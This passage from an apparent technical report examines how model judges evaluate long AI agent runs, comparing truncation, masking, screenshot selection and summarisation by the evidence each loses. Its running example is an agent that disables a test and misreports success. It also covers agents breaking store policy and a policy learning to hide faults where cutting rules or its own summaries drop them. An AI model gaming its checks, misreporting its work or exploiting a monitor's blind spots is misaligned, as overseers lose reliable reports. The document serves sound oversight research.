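In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to list the errors in a trace, with the type of each error and the span where it occurred. A span is one recorded unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call. Four experts had marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The bug-fixing traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and the longest research trace had 7.5 million. Three of the models couldn't process the bug-fixing traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the span right for 11% of the errors across the two sets.

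Longer traces tended to have lower scores, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.38. Squaring these suggests that length accounts for only about 8–14% of the variation.

Two groups have since rerun the test with newer models that read the whole trace in one pass. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) and *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) report the results. Each cell gives the percentage score on research traces, then on bug-fixing traces.

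| Judge | Types of error (F1) | Location | Type and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Deshpande and colleagues) | 39 / 15 | 55 / 24 | 18 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (Madvil and colleagues) | 43 / 50 | 29 / 7 | 15 / 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Sanayei and colleagues) | 46 / 47 | 55 / 21 | 22 / 4 |

The newer models are much better at recognizing which kinds of error occur in a long bug-fixing trace, but no better at locating them. The rows are only roughly comparable. Madvil and colleagues left out traces that overflowed GPT-5.4's context window, which were 6% of the research traces and 23% of the bug-fixing ones. They also describe location accuracy as the share of spans flagged by the judge that were correct, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of marked spans that the judge found.

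Some of the low location scores may have causes other than poor reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on the bug-fixing traces, though more than a quarter of TRAIL's spans contain an error, so random picks should hit a few. The model may have miscopied the spans' long identifiers. The labels are also inconsistent. When an agent kept calling a scrolling tool with malformed arguments, the annotators sometimes marked the tool call and sometimes the model call that produced it. Still, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always guessing the middle step matched the marked step in 10% of research traces and 3% of bug-fixing traces, while a GPT-4o judge never did. GPT-4o is an old model, but doing worse than a fixed guess means it wasn't locating the errors.

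### When long runs distort a comparison of agents

A judge that does worse on long runs can be unfair to agents that take longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web-agent runs labelled by experts. Among the shortest third of runs, three judges recognized 84–88% of the successful ones as successes. Among the longest third, which includes runs that hit a cap, they recognized 18–48%. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

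Evaluators sometimes correct a judge's success rates with error rates measured once on a labelled sample. Let s₀ be the share of successes the judge recognized in that sample and t₀ the share of failures. If the judge recognizes a share s of a particular agent's successes, and t₀ of its failures as before, the corrected rate is off by

θ(s − s₀) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1),

where θ is the agent's true success rate. Take s₀ = 0.8 and t₀ = 0.9, and an agent that succeeds half the time but in long runs, where s = 0.4. The error is −0.29, so the agent appears to succeed 21% of the time. A less capable agent with shorter runs could easily rank above it.

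### Which questions suffer most

Current judges can answer some questions well even when the input is long. Wang and colleagues sent each whole computer-use run to a judge in a single request. As described earlier, that judge was nearly as good as a person at telling which subgoals the agent had completed. Sanayei and colleagues gave a judge specific criteria to check, such as whether the agent had consulted a certain bank account before reporting a total. Putting the full trace in the judge's context, instead of having it look up passages, changed its F1 score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. The runs in that second study were fairly short, with a median of 53 recorded events.

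GPT-5.4's location accuracy on TRAIL also rose when Madvil and colleagues had it assess one span at a time, from 29% to 82% on research traces and from 7% to 86% on bug-fixing traces. They work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and were testing their own framework, but the gain is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Judges seem to do best when the question names what to look for and the evidence is in one place. They do worse when they have to locate an error the question doesn't describe, connect distant steps, or rule out a problem anywhere in the run. In the original TRAIL tests, nearly all models scored zero at detecting failures to keep track of earlier context, while all of them detected some fabricated statements.

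For the build repair, "Did the agent disable or delete any test?" is therefore a better question than "Did the agent do anything wrong?" because the judge can answer it by finding one edit, without first working out why the edit matters. But a list of such questions covers only the faults its writer thought of, so a developer may still want to ask the open question. The developer should trust a "no" to that question less as the run gets longer.

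## Cutting a run to fit without rewriting it

When a run is longer than the judge can read reliably, the developer can delete part of it. Unlike a summary, the remaining text is exactly what the agent wrote or a tool returned, so the judge can quote it as evidence. But a fixed rule for what to delete removes the same kind of evidence every time, so the developer can work out in advance which faults it will hide.

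### Keeping the start, the end or both

Suppose the judge of the build repair can read 50,000 tokens reliably, a quarter of the run. Three simple cuts would fit:

| What the judge gets | Steps | Disabled test (step 37) | Closing report (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 tokens | 1–50 | Included | Missing |
| Last 50,000 tokens | 151–200 | Missing | Included |
| 25,000 tokens from each end | 1–25 and 176–200 | Missing | Included |

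None of these views contains both the edit and the misleading claim. The first includes the edit only because the agent happened to make it early, and the judge can't see whether the agent restored the test later.

Some evaluators cut the end of a record, and others cut the beginning. In *YouRA* (2026), which tests a system for automating research, each judge received a task description, a paper, code, result files and experiment logs. When a request was too long, the evaluators kept the task description and paper whole and trimmed the rest from the end until it fit. If the files were in that order, the logs would be cut first, and a judge could see a result without any record of the experiment that produced it. For some web tasks, *FocusMem* (2026) uses a judge that sees only the last five screenshots. That works if the final page shows everything that matters, but the judge misses a filter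 that the agent set earlier and that the final page doesn't display.

Restoring the deleted text doesn't help if the judge wouldn't recognize the fault anyway. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined customer-service runs. In 11 of them, the agent changed the database when company policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of these runs, and giving it the untruncated transcript made no difference. A short program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

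### Masking tool outputs

Observation masking removes tool outputs and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. The usual version spares the most recent outputs. At turn t, with a window of M turns, the output oᵢ of an earlier turn i becomes

oᵢ′ = pᵢ if i < t − M, and oᵢ otherwise,

where pᵢ is a placeholder, such as a note of how many lines are missing.

This saves a lot of space because outputs make up most of the record. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that they account for about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a coding agent. If the build repair has the same proportions, each step contains 160 tokens of reasoning and action and 840 tokens of output. Keeping the reasoning and actions from all 200 steps plus the last ten outputs takes 200 × 160 + 10 × 840 = 40,400 tokens, about a fifth of the original.

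Masking keeps the edit at step 37 because it is an action, but removes everything that appears only in tool output, such as a test log that lists one skipped test, an error message the agent ignored, or a figure the agent later misquoted. The judge then has nothing to check the agent's account of the data against. The loss is worse on a desktop or a website, where most actions are clicks.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared two ways to shorten an agent's working history, masking and summarizing. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified in three setups: with its full history, with all but the last 10 outputs masked, and with a model summarizing 21 turns at a time while leaving the last 10 turns intact. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

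| Model | Full history | Masked | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

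Masking was the cheapest method for four of the five models and generally solved about as many problems as summarizing. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which did significantly worse with either kind of shortening, especially summaries. Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking, perhaps because the summaries hid signs of failure that would have made the agent stop. In a smaller test on 50 problems, masking first and summarizing only after many turns cost 7% less than masking alone.

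These experiments tested agents' own memory, not judges. An agent mainly needs to know the current state of the code, and it can rerun a command or reopen a file if it needs an old output. A judge needs early outputs as much as late ones, and without tools it can't get them back. The best window size also varied between agents. Ten turns worked best in SWE-agent, but a window of ten sharply reduced performance in OpenHands, another coding agent. The researchers had to raise it to 58 there to match the performance of summarizing.

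### Removing repeats

Agents often open the same file or run the same command many times. Replacing an exact repeat with a marker that points to the first copy loses almost no information, as long as the marker stays where the repeat was. If the repeated steps are deleted entirely, the judge can't see that the agent tried the same failing call ten times.

Near-repeats are more dangerous to cut than exact repeats. Two test logs from the build repair might differ only in that one shows 212 tests passed and the other shows 211 passed and one skipped. A rule that treats them as the same text deletes the only output that shows the fault. A safer rule would replace the matching lines and keep every line that changed.

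### Choosing key screenshots

A judge can also keep the parts of a run that seem most relevant to the task. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge this way for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. It has three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots at or above a threshold. According to *FocusMem*, the official settings keep those rated 3 or higher, up to a maximum of fifty.
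3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with two earlier designs on runs that people had labelled. The first judge got the list of actions and only the final screenshot, which masks every screen but the last. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes the same design, with the agent's thoughts included. The second judge got every screenshot and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. With o4-mini as the judge model, the two earlier designs matched the human labels on 79.5% and 78.7% of runs respectively, compared with 85.7% for WebJudge. The first lacked the intermediate screens, while the second had too many images to process and tended to accept false claims in the final answer. Both did considerably worse on longer runs by OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, while WebJudge's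 agreement with the labels stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because of those false claims, so it can't detect that an agent found the right page and then told the user something wrong. It is also likely to drop screenshots unrelated to the key points. If an agent buys the requested laptop and adds a warranty that nobody asked for, the screenshot of the warranty may get a low rating because the task doesn't mention one. The only remaining record of the warranty might then be a click in the list of actions.

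Later tests of WebJudge produced different estimates of its accuracy. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge based on Qwen3.5-27B matched human judgments on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passing 7 and wrongly failing 14. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found many more errors in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They compared WebJudge with their Universal Verifier, which picks the most relevant screenshots separately for each success criterion, so that evidence for one doesn't crowd out evidence for another. It also checks the run separately for unrequested side effects. Each table cell gives the percentage on 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's own annotators, then on 106 labelled by outside annotators.

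| Judge | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

A stronger model made WebJudge stricter, so it passed fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier does better overall, but only partly because it selects screenshots better. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of its improvement during development to better criteria. They also developed it on the 140 internal runs, and the outside annotators saw its criteria before labeling the runs, which may have favored it. Their definition of success is fairly strict. They reviewed 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s annotators had called successful and rejected 8.

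Some evidence doesn't appear in any screenshot. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested a judge that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, picks the steps most likely to contain evidence, then looks at the screenshots from those steps. The judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 runs, while programs that inspected the application's state matched on 113. The gap was larger for tasks with a lot of terminal work, because a screenshot shows only a small part of the terminal's text.

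### Choosing relevant files

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. It splits each paper into hundreds of small requirements, which a judge grades one at a time. Because the submissions are too large to read in one go, the judge ranks the submitted files by relevance to each requirement and reads only the top ten, along with the paper and the full list of requirements.

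The kind of requirement also determines which files the judge can choose from. When checking whether the agent wrote the right code, the judge sees the source code but not the outputs. When checking whether the results match the paper, it sees the outputs, the log and the script that ran everything, but not the rest of the source code. A program that just wrote the paper's numbers into a results file could therefore pass the results check, and only the code checks could expose it.

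With o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against expert grades on five replication attempts, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The judge reads only ten files at a time, but it reads them again for every requirement, so grading one submission took about 50 million input tokens and cost $66. Papers have an average of 416 requirements, which works out to roughly 120,000 tokens per requirement.

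The judge misses any relevant evidence in the eleventh file and everything outside the submission. PaperBench forbids agents from looking at the original authors' code, but the submitted files may not show whether an agent did. Starace and colleagues therefore used a program to search the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to zero.

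### Shrinking the least suspicious outputs first

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which combines several of these methods. It was built at Huawei for runs that developers must rejudge whenever they change a prompt or a model.

Before judging any runs, a language model looks through a collection of past tool outputs and writes rules for spotting suspicious ones. A rule can label a step "warning" or "error", and a step that matches no rule is "ok". From then on, a program prepares each run without calling a model:

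1. It applies the rules to every step's output and marks the areas around warnings and errors as places the judge should look.
2. It rewrites structured outputs, such as tables of data, in a more compact format.
3. It replaces text that already appeared in an earlier output with a reference marker.
4. It gives each output a minimum length, or floor, that depends on its label. The floor is lowest for ok outputs and highest for errors, and an output shorter than its floor stays whole.
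5. While the run is too long, it shrinks the longest ok output until it is level with the next longest, then shrinks both together, and so on. It moves on to warnings only when every ok output has reached its floor, and to errors only after that.
6. Within each shortened output, it picks the passages most similar to the task and to the step's input, while avoiding passages that resemble each other.

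If the run is still too long, the program truncates it. Otherwise, the record keeps each step's input, type and label, and a judge model produces the verdict, the suspected failure steps and an explanation in one call.

Suppose five outputs have to fit into 15,000 characters, and the floor for ok outputs is 500. (Phan and colleagues don't give the floors they used.)

| Label | Original length | After the first cut | Final length |
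|---|---|---|---|
| ok | 8,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| ok | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| ok | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| warning | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| error | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **23,000** | **21,000** | **15,000** |

The two longest ok outputs together lose 8,000 characters, and the other three lose nothing, so a fault is most likely to disappear if it is in a long output that looks normal. Suppose the 8,000-character output comes from a clean-up script that ran without errors, and one line shows that the script removed a test. If the program kept passages at random, that line would have a 3 in 8 chance of surviving. Its real chance may be lower, because the program favors passages that resemble the task, and removing a test wasn't part of the task.

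The labels often protect nothing, because the rules alone flagged a step in only 25 of 44 failed runs in one dataset and 9 of 29 in the other. In the remaining runs, every output was apparently "ok", so the program simply shortened the longest ones. In one failed run from these datasets, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and the agent cancelled the entire order. No tool reported an error, because the cancellation worked.

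### How LiteTrajEval compares with AgentRx

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with the more expensive method from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). AgentRx writes constraints that the run should satisfy, checks them step by step, and gives the list of violations to a judge, which identifies the critical step. Both methods used GPT-5-mini. The runs came from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and from τ-bench's retail tasks.

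| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One: runs in which it reported a failure | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Magentic-One: marked failures located within three steps | 35 of 77 | 64 of 77 |
| Retail: runs in which it reported a failure | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Retail: marked failures located within three steps | 16 of 27 | 23 of 28 |
| Total cost | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Total time | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

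LiteTrajEval located more failures at about one sixth of the cost. The published results also include a stricter measure, which counts only predictions within one step of a marked failure. On Magentic-One, they list AgentRx's score on this measure as 40.2% and its count as 21 out of 77, which is actually 27.3%. The count may be a misprint for 31, which would give 40.3%. LiteTrajEval scored 66.2%, higher than any of these figures.

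All 73 runs were failures, so the comparison can't show how often either method would report a failure in a good run. A judge that always named some step would have a perfect detection rate. The measure of location also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, which probably helps LiteTrajEval because it can list several suspected steps, while AgentRx looks for one critical step. In the garden hose run, LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, and the annotators had marked step 33. AgentRx named step 11, an unrelated violation. The Magentic-One runs averaged almost two marked failures each, so a method that names one step would miss many of them. The retail runs averaged about one, and the gap between the two methods is smaller there but still substantial.

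The results also provide little evidence about the effect of cutting. LiteTrajEval limits each run to 50,000 characters, but the retail runs averaged 35,870, so many of them needed little or no shortening. The researchers didn't test the same judge on the full runs, so the improvement could come from the hints or the judge's instructions instead.

The limit would be far too low for the build repair. At about four characters per token, the agent's reasoning and actions alone would take up some 128,000 characters, so the program would have to fall back on truncation even after deleting every output. The method suits Huawei's own runs much better, because they have several dozen steps.

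### Choosing a cutting rule

The developer should first identify which text could change the answer to the judge's question. To find out whether an agent disabled a test, the judge needs the agent's edits and commands, so masking most outputs is reasonable. But the judge needs the outputs that the agent relied on if the question is whether the agent reported its data correctly. Selecting text by relevance suits questions about whether the agent did what the user asked, but it is a poor way to find things the user didn't ask for.

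Checks that a program can do should run on the full record before anyone cuts it, as with PaperBench's search for forbidden addresses. It then makes sense to remove exact repeats first, then old outputs, and to cut by position only if the record is still too long. When cutting by position, it is usually best to keep both ends, so that the judge at least gets the task and the closing report.

The judge should also be able to see where something is missing. Im tested safeguards that checked an agent's database changes against a selection of the evidence. In the cases Im traced, the selection had left out the order's status or the customer's proof of identity, so the safeguards rejected valid requests. Marking the gaps and letting the judge answer "can't tell" would help it avoid treating missing evidence as proof of a violation.

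Before running a judge, a developer can plant a recognizable fault in a few dozen runs, apply the cutting rule, and search the shortened text for the fault. Some of the faults should be in long outputs that look normal. The share of runs that still contain the evidence is the largest share in which any judge could catch the fault without guessing. The developer should repeat the test if the verdicts become training rewards, because the policy may learn to put its faults where the rule deletes them.

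## Summarizing a run for the judge and what the summary loses

A one-page summary can cover all 200 steps of the build repair, which a truncated record of that length can't do. But the model writing it has to choose what to include, and it might leave out the edit at step 37 or describe it as "cleaned up the parser tests". The judge can't detect either problem from the summary alone. The risk grows each time a model rewrites the evidence before the judge reads it, so how the developer organizes the summarizing matters.

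### Trees and chains

A run that is too long for the judge is often too long for the summarizer too, so the developer splits it into chunks B₁, …, B_K. In a tree, a model f summarizes each chunk separately and then summarizes the summaries:

T = f(f(B₁), f(B₂), …, f(B_K)).

If the summaries don't fit into one request, the tree gets another level. In a chain, the model keeps a single summary m and updates it after each chunk:

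m_k = f(m_{k−1}, B_k).

The judge then reads the last version, m_K.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) describes an early example of the tree. A version of GPT-3 trained for the task at OpenAI summarized short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. This made supervision easier, because a person could check a summary of a few pages against those pages without reading the book.

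Agents that compact their own history produce a chain of summaries, each built on the last. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI summarize by default. The VitaBench judge that reads a run in segments and carries a tally forward also produces a chain.

A tree treats early and late chunks alike, and its first level can run in parallel. But the model summarizing one chunk doesn't know what happened in the others. In the build repair, one summarizer sees the agent switch off a test while working on other errors, and another sees the suite pass at the end. Neither has much reason to report a problem. In a chain, the summarizer can carry forward the note "one test still disabled" and, if the note survives to the end, see that the agent never re-enabled the test.

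STITCH, a system for choosing training data from coding runs, combines the two structures. The CodeArts Model Team describes it in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). After a first statistical filter, it analyzes each remaining run in three stages:

1. A program splits the run where it is safe to do so, such as after a tool has returned its output. It takes the first safe point after a minimum length, but cuts anyway if it finds none before a maximum length.
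2. A model reads each chunk together with a short memory from the previous chunk. It describes the subtasks in the chunk, scores each from 1 to 10, and writes a new memory for the next chunk.
3. A model reads all the descriptions and scores and evaluates the whole run.

The third stage doesn't receive the memories. If the memory after the first chunk mentions the disabled test, that can affect how the model scores the second chunk, but the final evaluation takes the disabled test into account only if a subtask description also mentions it.

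The team tested STITCH by training models on the data it selected. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 26.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after training on data from ordinary rejection sampling, and 43.4% with STITCH's data. For GLM-4.7, a much larger model, the figures were 66.8%, 64.8% and 68.4%. STITCH's data seem to be better than the rejection-sampling data, but the comparison covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the carried memory contributed or how accurate the scores were.

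### One fact for each step

Another option is to summarize each step separately and give the judge the full list of summaries. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* to choose the best of several attempts at a desktop task. They now call their method Behavior Judge, but *Surfer 2* (2025) uses its original name, Behavior Best-of-N.

For each step, a model looks at the screenshot before the action, the action, and the screenshot after it, then writes down what changed. If the action was a click, the program marks the spot on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop of the same area from the second. This helps catch cases where the agent proceeds as if it had saved a file but the click missed the button. The list of facts, with the run's first and last screenshots, is its behaviour narrative. A judge compares the narratives of all the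 attempts in one request and picks a winner.

The researchers tried other ways of presenting the same ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini at each task in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time.

| What the judge compared | Success rate of the chosen attempts |
|---|---|
| A summary of 3–6 sentences per attempt | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
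| Behaviour narratives | 60.2% |

The narratives beat captions by about 12 of the 361 tasks. The screenshot judge was at a disadvantage because it could take only about 50 images in total, or five per attempt. The short summaries still did worst, though they were the easiest to read.

The researchers also checked the judge's choices among ten attempts by GPT-5, a stronger model, on 159 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. According to the benchmark's scripts, the judge chose correctly 78.4% of the time. The researchers reviewed the 35 misses by hand and counted only 12 as real errors. Eight came from mistakes in the narratives, such as a lost minus sign. In the other four, the judge preferred an attempt with a long list of clicks, in which the agent had overwritten a program's correct work, to one in which the program did everything in one step. A summary with one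 line per step can make a run with many steps look more thorough than an efficient one.

For the build repair, such a narrative would have 200 short entries, including one for step 37. A model rewrites each fact only once. The model writing the entry for step 37 has no information about whether the agent will restore the test, but the judge can see that no later entry records the agent restoring it.

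### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Take a run of 13 million tokens, as long as the research evaluation described earlier, and split it into 130 chunks of 100,000 tokens. Suppose that a fact survives each rewrite with probability 0.99, independently of what happened in earlier rewrites. In a two-level tree, every fact goes through two rewrites, so it reaches the judge with probability 0.99² ≈ 0.98. In a chain, a fact from chunk i goes through 131 − i rewrites:

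| Where the fact first appears | Two-level tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.98 | 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27 |
| Chunk 66 | 0.98 | 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52 |
| Chunk 130 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average over all chunks | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The chain mostly loses early evidence. For a fact from the first chunk to be as likely to survive in the chain as in the tree, the summarizer could drop only about one fact in 6,500 at each rewrite. If each fact had a 0.9 probability of surviving each summarization step, the tree would keep 81% of the facts, and the chain would keep about one in a million of those from the first chunk.

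If each summary in the tree has 1,000 tokens, the second level has to read 130,000 tokens at once, and the first level has to shrink each chunk a hundredfold, which makes 0.99 optimistic. Adding a third level would help, and at 0.99 per level the overall figure would still be 0.97.

Losses in successive rewrites are probably not independent, because the same summarizer tends to make the same choices each time. Suppose it always drops one kind of fact out of 100 and keeps the rest. The average survival rate is then 0.99 after the first rewrite and after the 130th, so the chain does no worse than the tree. But if the dropped kind is "edits to test files", the judge will miss every disabled test with either structure. Survival may also fall over time, because a fixed-length summary has to cover more and more history.

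Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gives some direct evidence against independence. An agent audited source files in a session that forced it to compact its history 108 times. At the start it read ten made-up facts, such as a build-freeze code, from a file that the experiment then deleted. The first summary contained none of them. Much later, one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The next two summaries contained all ten, and the one after that contained none.

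In a second run, a tool showed the agent the ten facts again after each of 138 compactions. All ten appeared in 53 summaries and none in the other 85. No summary in either run contained only some of the facts. If each fact had survived independently with probability 53/138, fewer than one summary in 10,000 would contain all ten.

The summarizer also wrote things that weren't true. In a pilot, its summary stated that the agent had kept all ten facts in memory but included none of them. In the second run, the agent invented a "Phase 52" of an audit that had 16 phases, and later summaries repeated the error. Saha's evidence is limited to one run per condition with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Saha built the memory tool. The ten facts were also unrelated to auditing files, so it was reasonable for the summarizer to drop them. A judge's summarizer may face a similar problem, though, because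 a disabled test can look irrelevant to repairing a build.

### What handover experiments add

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes between the loss caused by rewriting once and by rewriting repeatedly. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Playing a game once, called a life, was rarely enough to work out its rules, but a designer could state them in 300 characters. Each agent in a chain of eight played one life and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. Liu varied what the note's writer could read and what the next agent received. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of 5 in the last four lives, on the ten games where handing over lost the most.

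| What each new life starts from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own complete history | 4.24 |

About 70% of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the games with the largest losses exaggerates the effect, but over all 56 games GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost. Telling the writer to list confirmed, rejected and open ideas barely helped. If a fact was right in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it was also right in the following note 89% of the time. That is well below the 99% assumed above, although 300 characters is a very tight limit.

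A developer who wants a summary for a judge should therefore have a model write it from the logged steps, not from the agent's own compaction summaries. If the log no longer exists, a longer summary is the second-best option. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 3.83 with notes of 1,500 characters, but doubling the limit again did not raise the score further.

These experiments measure how well agents continue their work, not how well judges grade it. Agents can often make up for a bad summary by looking things up again. All twelve coding runs in Saha's main experiment compacted at least once and still passed their tests. Across nine of them, Saha counted 61 rereads, 24 of which were of material the agent had read before a compaction. A judge with only the summary can't go back to the original material, so success rates after compaction probably understate what the judge would lose.

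A judge's summarizer has one advantage over an agent compacting its own history. The developer can give the summarizer the grading criteria from the start, whereas the agent has to compact its history before anyone knows what the agent will need later.

### What tends to disappear

Exact values are among the first details a summary loses. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary reporting that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but omitting how strongly it acts on each. In the build repair, a summary might replace "211 passed, 1 skipped" with "the tests pass".

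Summaries drop constraints more often than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions before a compaction. A model judged whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept about 81% overall, but dropped 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. If a user says halfway through the build repair that the tests are off limits and the summary omits this, a judge may see nothing wrong with the edit at step 37. The developer can avoid this by copying every user message into the judge's view unchanged, which usually takes little space.

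Summaries can also lose failed attempts and isolated events. *You don't need long context* reports that summarizers tend to overemphasize whatever an agent repeats, even if it no longer matters, so dozens of routine test runs can crowd out a single edit. A narrative that records only changes would also omit a failed attempt to open a forbidden file, even though that attempt may matter a great deal to a judge deciding whether the agent followed the rules.

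Things the agent didn't do, such as rerunning the full test suite after its last edit, are the hardest to keep in a summary because no step records them. A fixed form can make some of these omissions visible. One handover prompt in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) has an approvals heading, under which the agent must write what it asked for and the exact answer, or "none". A form for the build repair could have fields for which tests the agent disabled, whether it restored them, and when it last ran the full suite. Liu's ledger didn't help much, but the agents writing it had seen only one life and a short note. A summarizer that has just read the steps may do better because it has the evidence to fill in the form.

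### Who writes the summary

The policy's own summary takes the least extra work to obtain, because the agent has often written one already. But if the judge's verdict becomes a reward, the policy gets a higher reward when its summary leaves out a fault. Training can reinforce these omissions without any intent to deceive. In the earlier example, 30% of the summaries of the faulty run mentioned the disabled test. If training cuts that to 3%, even the best judge can flag the faulty run at most 3 percentage points more often than the honest one.

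A copy of the policy can write the summary instead, starting with an empty context and reading the full log. The run's grade doesn't reward or punish the copy, so the copy has no direct incentive to leave anything out. Not having done the work also seems to be little disadvantage. In Liu's experiment, fresh agents with the full record did about as well as agents that had played all the earlier lives, even though the record contained screens and actions but no reasoning.

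However, a copy of the policy is likely to overlook the same things the policy does. If the developer updates the copy along with the policy during training, it also picks up the habits the policy learns. Freezing the copy before training starts keeps it from picking up those habits.

An independent model isn't directly rewarded for a good grade either, and its blind spots may differ from the policy's. But it has to be good at summarizing. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote its notes from the full record, it recovered a much smaller share of the loss than the two stronger models did, so a cheap independent summarizer might omit more than a copy of a strong policy. To compare the three possible summarizers, researchers would have to have each one summarize the same runs, give all the summaries to one judge, and check its verdicts against known faults. The compaction and handover studies didn't do this.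 Until someone does, a frozen copy or a strong independent model seems the safer choice for training, mainly because neither is rewarded for a good grade.

### Summaries that point back to the record

A human reviewer can check a summary more easily if every claim links to the steps behind it. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect for this purpose. In their 13-million-token example, Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the main agent's 580 outputs, along with up to three others on each side, and gave it a label such as "debugging" or "writing up". It did this five times. The report shows each output's most common label and how much the five labels differed.

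Only two outputs got the label "hypothesising", while 56 got "reflecting". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling may have missed them, since each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

All five readings agreed on 81.7% of the outputs. This shows the labels are fairly stable, but not that they are correct. The agent that did the research was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the readings could agree on a wrong label because the agent and labeller share a blind spot.

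Transect labelled the sub-agents, which produced most of the text, based on the instructions the main agent gave them. A sub-agent told to check citations would be labelled as doing citation work even if it invented the citations. The researchers therefore also looked up the references in public registries. They couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper that human researchers had written on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is fake, but the unconfirmed references give the reviewer a short list to check.

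Links help a reviewer find false claims, but they don't reveal what the summary left out. To estimate that, the reviewer has to read some steps that the summary doesn't mention. If 100 random steps of this kind contain no faults, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rest do. Sampling can detect frequent faults, but it will probably miss a single bad edit. For example, a random sample of 20 steps from the build repair has a 10% chance of including step 37.

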